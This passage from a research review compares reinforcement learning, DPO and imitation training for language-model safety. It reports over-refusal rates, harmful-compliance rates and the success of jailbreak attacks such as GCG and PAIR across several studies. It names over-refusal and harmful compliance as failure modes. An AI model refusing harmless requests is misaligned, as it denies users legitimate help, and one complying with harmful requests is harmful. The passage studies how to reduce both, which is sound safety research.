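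RL may contribute less in other companies' models. *SFT Drives Gemini's Safety Properties* compares the production versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash with versions trained only by imitation. The two versions of each model scored very similarly on several sets of safety benchmarks. Some of those benchmarks pose moral dilemmas, so they are only indirect evidence about refusals.

### The same trade-off curve or a better one

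Any assistant can reduce harmful compliance by refusing more. If it gets no better at recognising harmful requests, a new reward may only move it along the same trade-off curve between harmful compliance and over-refusal. A better curve has less over-refusal at the same level of harmful compliance. The most direct test is to train each method at several settings, plot the two error rates, and compare over-refusal where harmful compliance is equal.

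Many studies report only one point per method. A rough check is still possible if we assume that the model's suspicion follows a bell curve for harmful prompts and another, equally wide, for harmless ones. The distance between the two curves is

d = z(refusal rate on harmful prompts) − z(refusal rate on harmless prompts)

where z converts a rate into standard deviations, so that z(50%) = 0 and z(84%) is about 1. Moving the boundary changes both rates but leaves d the same.

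*Arabic Safety Alignment as Selective Refusal* (2026) reports both rates for several models after imitation and again after DPO. The table adds *InvThink*'s penalty for comparison:

| Change | Harmful prompts refused | Harmless prompts refused | d |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic, Llama: imitation to DPO | 92.8% → 96.2% | 22.0% → 31.3% | 2.23 → 2.26 |
| Arabic, Qwen 3B: imitation to DPO | 92.8% → 86.1% | 22.6% → 17.9% | 2.21 → 2.00 |
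| Arabic, ALLaM: imitation to DPO | 92.3% → 88.1% | 16.5% → 16.3% | 2.40 → 2.16 |
| *InvThink*: penalty added | 92.7% → 92.0% | 36.1% → 32.0% | 1.81 → 1.87 |

DPO made the Llama model stricter and the Qwen model more lenient, but neither got better at distinguishing harmful prompts from harmless ones. ALLaM answered more harmful prompts with almost no reduction in over-refusal. *InvThink*'s penalty also looks like a small shift along the same trade-off between refusing harmful prompts and answering harmless ones.

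*Aligning Large Language Models for Safety in African Languages* (2026) seems to show the opposite in Hausa. Its model refused 40.5% of benign prompts after imitation on the study's gold data and 11.0% after DPO, and it refused every harmful prompt in both cases. But if the harmful prompts are easy to recognise, a model could refuse all of them at many different thresholds. DPO may then have only made the model less inclined to refuse, without making it better at telling harmful prompts from benign ones. Testing on harder harmful prompts, which both models sometimes fail to refuse, would show whether it did.

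DPO can also leave behaviour unchanged while its training metrics improve. *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2* (2026) reports three attempts to use DPO on a small Portuguese model, none of which stopped it from complying with harmful requests. The paper points out that DPO's metrics compare the probabilities of two fixed texts. When the model writes freely, the first token largely determines whether it refuses, and the margin between the two texts can improve without changing that token. RL scores the text that the model writes, so a gain in reward has to show up in its behaviour during training.

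### Four training methods from one checkpoint

Kim and colleagues ran the most useful comparison of training methods, because they traced a curve for each one. They started with Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct and gave it a light imitation stage of about 3,600 examples with reasoning from DeepSeek-R1. From that checkpoint, they trained it further in three ways, with the same prompts and similar computation:

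- **Imitation** used eight DeepSeek-R1 responses per prompt, to match the eight rollouts in RL.
- **DPO** used four pairs of responses per prompt, ranked with the same reward as in RL. It also included an imitation loss on the better response.
- **TARS**, their own recipe, used GRPO and had the model reason before it answered.

They also trained a version with RL but without reasoning traces in either stage. A moderation service provided the RL reward for harmful prompts, and a general preference model that favours helpful answers provided it for harmless ones.

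The team gave each method 2,000 prompts and varied the harmful share from 10% to 90% in five steps. They measured safety as the share of attacks that failed on HarmBench, a set of 400 harmful requests, averaged over four attack types (GCG, AutoDAN, PAIR and PAP). They measured over-refusal on XSTest's safe prompts.

TARS had the best trade-off curve of the four. RL without reasoning did better than imitation with reasoning, so reasoning alone cannot explain TARS's advantage. Adding harmful prompts to the training data made the RL models safer and more likely to refuse, as the payoff analysis predicts, but hardly affected the models trained by imitation or DPO.

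With an equal mix of harmful and harmless prompts, TARS withstood 94.5% of PAIR attacks and the imitation model withstood 73.0%, counting only responses with completed reasoning. For GCG, the figures were 92.8% and 82.7%. GCG often kept TARS from finishing its reasoning, but TARS still withstood about 90% of attacks when those cases were included, compared with 82% for the imitation model. RL without reasoning did better than imitation under PAIR but worse under GCG.

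A weakness of the imitation baseline is that DeepSeek-R1 wrote its targets, apparently with no filtering for harmful answers or needless refusals. If DeepSeek-R1 sometimes complied with harmful requests, adding more of those requests would not make the student much safer. DPO is a more informative comparison because it used the same reward as RL to rank responses. It still did worse than RL, which suggests that fresh samples from the model being trained help. Rejection sampling with the same reward would test this directly.

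The team's other experiments help distinguish moving the refusal boundary from changing the curve itself. When the preference model also supplied the reward for harmful prompts, the results fell on nearly the same curve but covered a narrower range. Adding ambiguous OR-Bench prompts to the harmless ones shifted the whole curve, giving fewer refusals at similar safety. Heavier imitation training before RL, with a higher learning rate and twice as many passes, made the curve worse and narrower. Similarly, RL added less to guard models after thorough imitation training.

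A reward for helpfulness on harmless prompts does not always prevent over-refusal. *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* (2026) started GRPO from the TARS imitation checkpoint. On harmful prompts, it rewarded harmful reasoning followed by a safe final answer, to teach the model to recover from a bad start. Answers quickly became safe, but training kept changing the reasoning. Harmful and harmless prompts shared one limit on how far the model could drift, and the imbalance between them made over-refusal worse.

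### RL with and without a second model

Zhang and colleagues at Meta trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, giving a reward of 1 only when a response was both safe and not a needless refusal. Their full method, WaltzRL, also trains a second model to give feedback. If that model labels a response unsafe or overcautious, it suggests changes, and the assistant writes a new version. The feedback model's reward depends on how much its advice improves the assistant's response.

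The figures are averages in percent over three attack tests and two over-refusal tests:

| System | Successful attacks | Over-refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Original assistant | 26.5 | 25.7 |
| Original assistant with Llama Guard 4 | 9.0 | 29.8 |
| Assistant after RL | 12.2 | 8.6 |
| Assistant after RL, with Llama Guard 4 | 5.3 | 14.9 |
| Original assistant with untrained feedback model | 13.4 | 12.7 |
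| WaltzRL | 3.7 | 7.6 |

RL on the assistant alone reduced both errors and so reached a better curve, with d, the rough measure above, rising from 1.28 to 2.53. Some of this gain comes from familiar material, since the training prompts came from the same two collections as the WildJailbreak and OR-Bench tests. On FORTRESS, which supplied no training prompts, successful attacks fell from 40.4% to 22.8% and over-refusal from 6.0% to 5.2%. The curve still improved (d rose from 1.80 to 2.37), but nearly all the improvement came from fewer successful attacks. Zhang and colleagues have no imitation baseline, so their results show that RL can improve the curve but don't show whether imitation could do the same.

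Llama Guard 4 reduced successful attacks but increased over-refusal in both cases. Unlike the feedback model, a guard that only blocks responses can't turn a refusal into an answer. But a correct verdict from the feedback model isn't enough. When Zhang and colleagues gave the original assistant a standard sentence based on the correct verdict, over-refusal was 16.6% and 7.0% of attacks succeeded. With a trained feedback model and the assistant still unchanged, over-refusal was 14.2% and 5.1% of attacks succeeded. The assistant seems to answer requests that look dangerous only when given a reason.

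### Imitation of the model's own safe answers

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking GRPO for Large Reasoning Model Safety Alignment*, compared GRPO with several kinds of imitation on four reasoning models. One of these, ThinkSafe, trains a model on safe responses that it generated itself. Beacon is the team's own combination of GRPO and imitation. Each cell gives the average rate of harmful responses on three tests, then the over-refusal rate on XSTest, both in percent:

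| Model | Before training | GRPO | ThinkSafe | Beacon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 29.8 / 0.8 | 33.0 / 0.8 | 5.8 / 2.8 | 1.9 / 1.2 |
| Qwen3-8B | 26.0 / 0.4 | 20.0 / 2.0 | 5.6 / 1.2 | 2.1 / 1.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-7B | 57.9 / 1.2 | 30.8 / 6.4 | 39.2 / 0.4 | 21.5 / 0.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-8B | 52.0 / 0.4 | 13.0 / 25.6 | 24.9 / 1.6 | 8.2 / 0.4 |

On the Qwen models, ThinkSafe produced far fewer harmful responses than GRPO at a similar level of over-refusal. On the DeepSeek models, GRPO was safer but refused more, so these results alone do not show which method has the better trade-off between safety and over-refusal. GRPO's poor average on Qwen3-4B comes from one test, StrongREJECT, where harmful responses rose from 8.3% to 32.0%.

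Two other imitation methods closely match GRPO's rate of harmful responses, which allows a direct comparison of over-refusal. On Qwen3-8B, SafeKey had 20.2% harmful responses and 8.8% over-refusal, compared with 2.0% over-refusal for GRPO. On the 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, STAR-1 had 14.1% harmful responses and 12.0% over-refusal, compared with 25.6% over-refusal for GRPO. These methods may differ in their training data as well as their objective, but the results show that neither RL nor imitation always gives the better trade-off between harmful responses and over-refusal.

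Chen and colleagues attribute GRPO's difficulties to a lack of safe rollouts. In their initial experiment, half of the groups of eight contained only unsafe responses, so every advantage in those groups was zero. Adding a bonus for varied outputs to the training objective then spreads probability over other responses, most of them also unsafe. The unsafe answers became more diverse, but their share stayed high.

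Beacon deals with this by adding imitation of a safe reference response on harmful prompts, which supplies safe answers that RL could not find. In an ablation on Qwen3-8B, this raised the share of safe rollouts from 24.3% to 49.7%, but also raised over-refusal from 10.2% to 14.4%. Two measures for harmless prompts then reduced over-refusal to 1.2%: a reward that a safe but unhelpful response could not maximise, and a penalty for drifting from the original model. With only one of them, over-refusal was 6.6% or 7.8%, depending on which was used.

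RL can therefore move an assistant to a better curve, and the evidence is strongest when the reward covers both errors and the prompts include harmless ones that look dangerous. Imitation can too, especially when the targets are the model's own safe responses. Changing only the penalty for refusals may just move the boundary.

### What carries over to guard models

The comparison at equal harmful compliance applies directly to guards, where it becomes recall at a fixed false positive rate. The payoff analysis also applies, but a guard is less likely to collapse into flagging everything, because its usual reward compares the verdict with a label, so a false alarm on safe content already gets no reward. Collapse is a risk only when nearly all the training items have the same label.

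RL's advantage over imitation carries over less well from assistants to guards. An assistant can respond acceptably to a prompt in many ways, and RL can search among them for a response that is both safe and helpful, whereas a guard is usually rewarded only for its verdict. The assistant's reward depends on a judge or preference model, so errors in that model matter more than they would for a guard rewarded against expert labels.

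When every rollout is wrong, a guard is simpler to correct than an assistant, because imitation can train it on the recorded label. To correct an assistant, a person or another model has to write a safe response.

An assistant can give a partial answer, while a guard can only give a yes-or-no verdict, and partial answers make over-refusal harder to measure. *OPIUM* (2026), which presents a way to adjust a model's internal activations, sorts responses to harmless prompts into refusals, safe partial answers and full answers. With OPIUM, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct gave full answers to 61.3% of the prompts and full or partial answers to 94.3%. Its over-refusal rate is therefore 5.7% if partial answers count as help and 38.7% if they count as refusals. Depending on how partial answers are counted, an RL stage that replaces refusals with them could look like a large improvement or no improvement.
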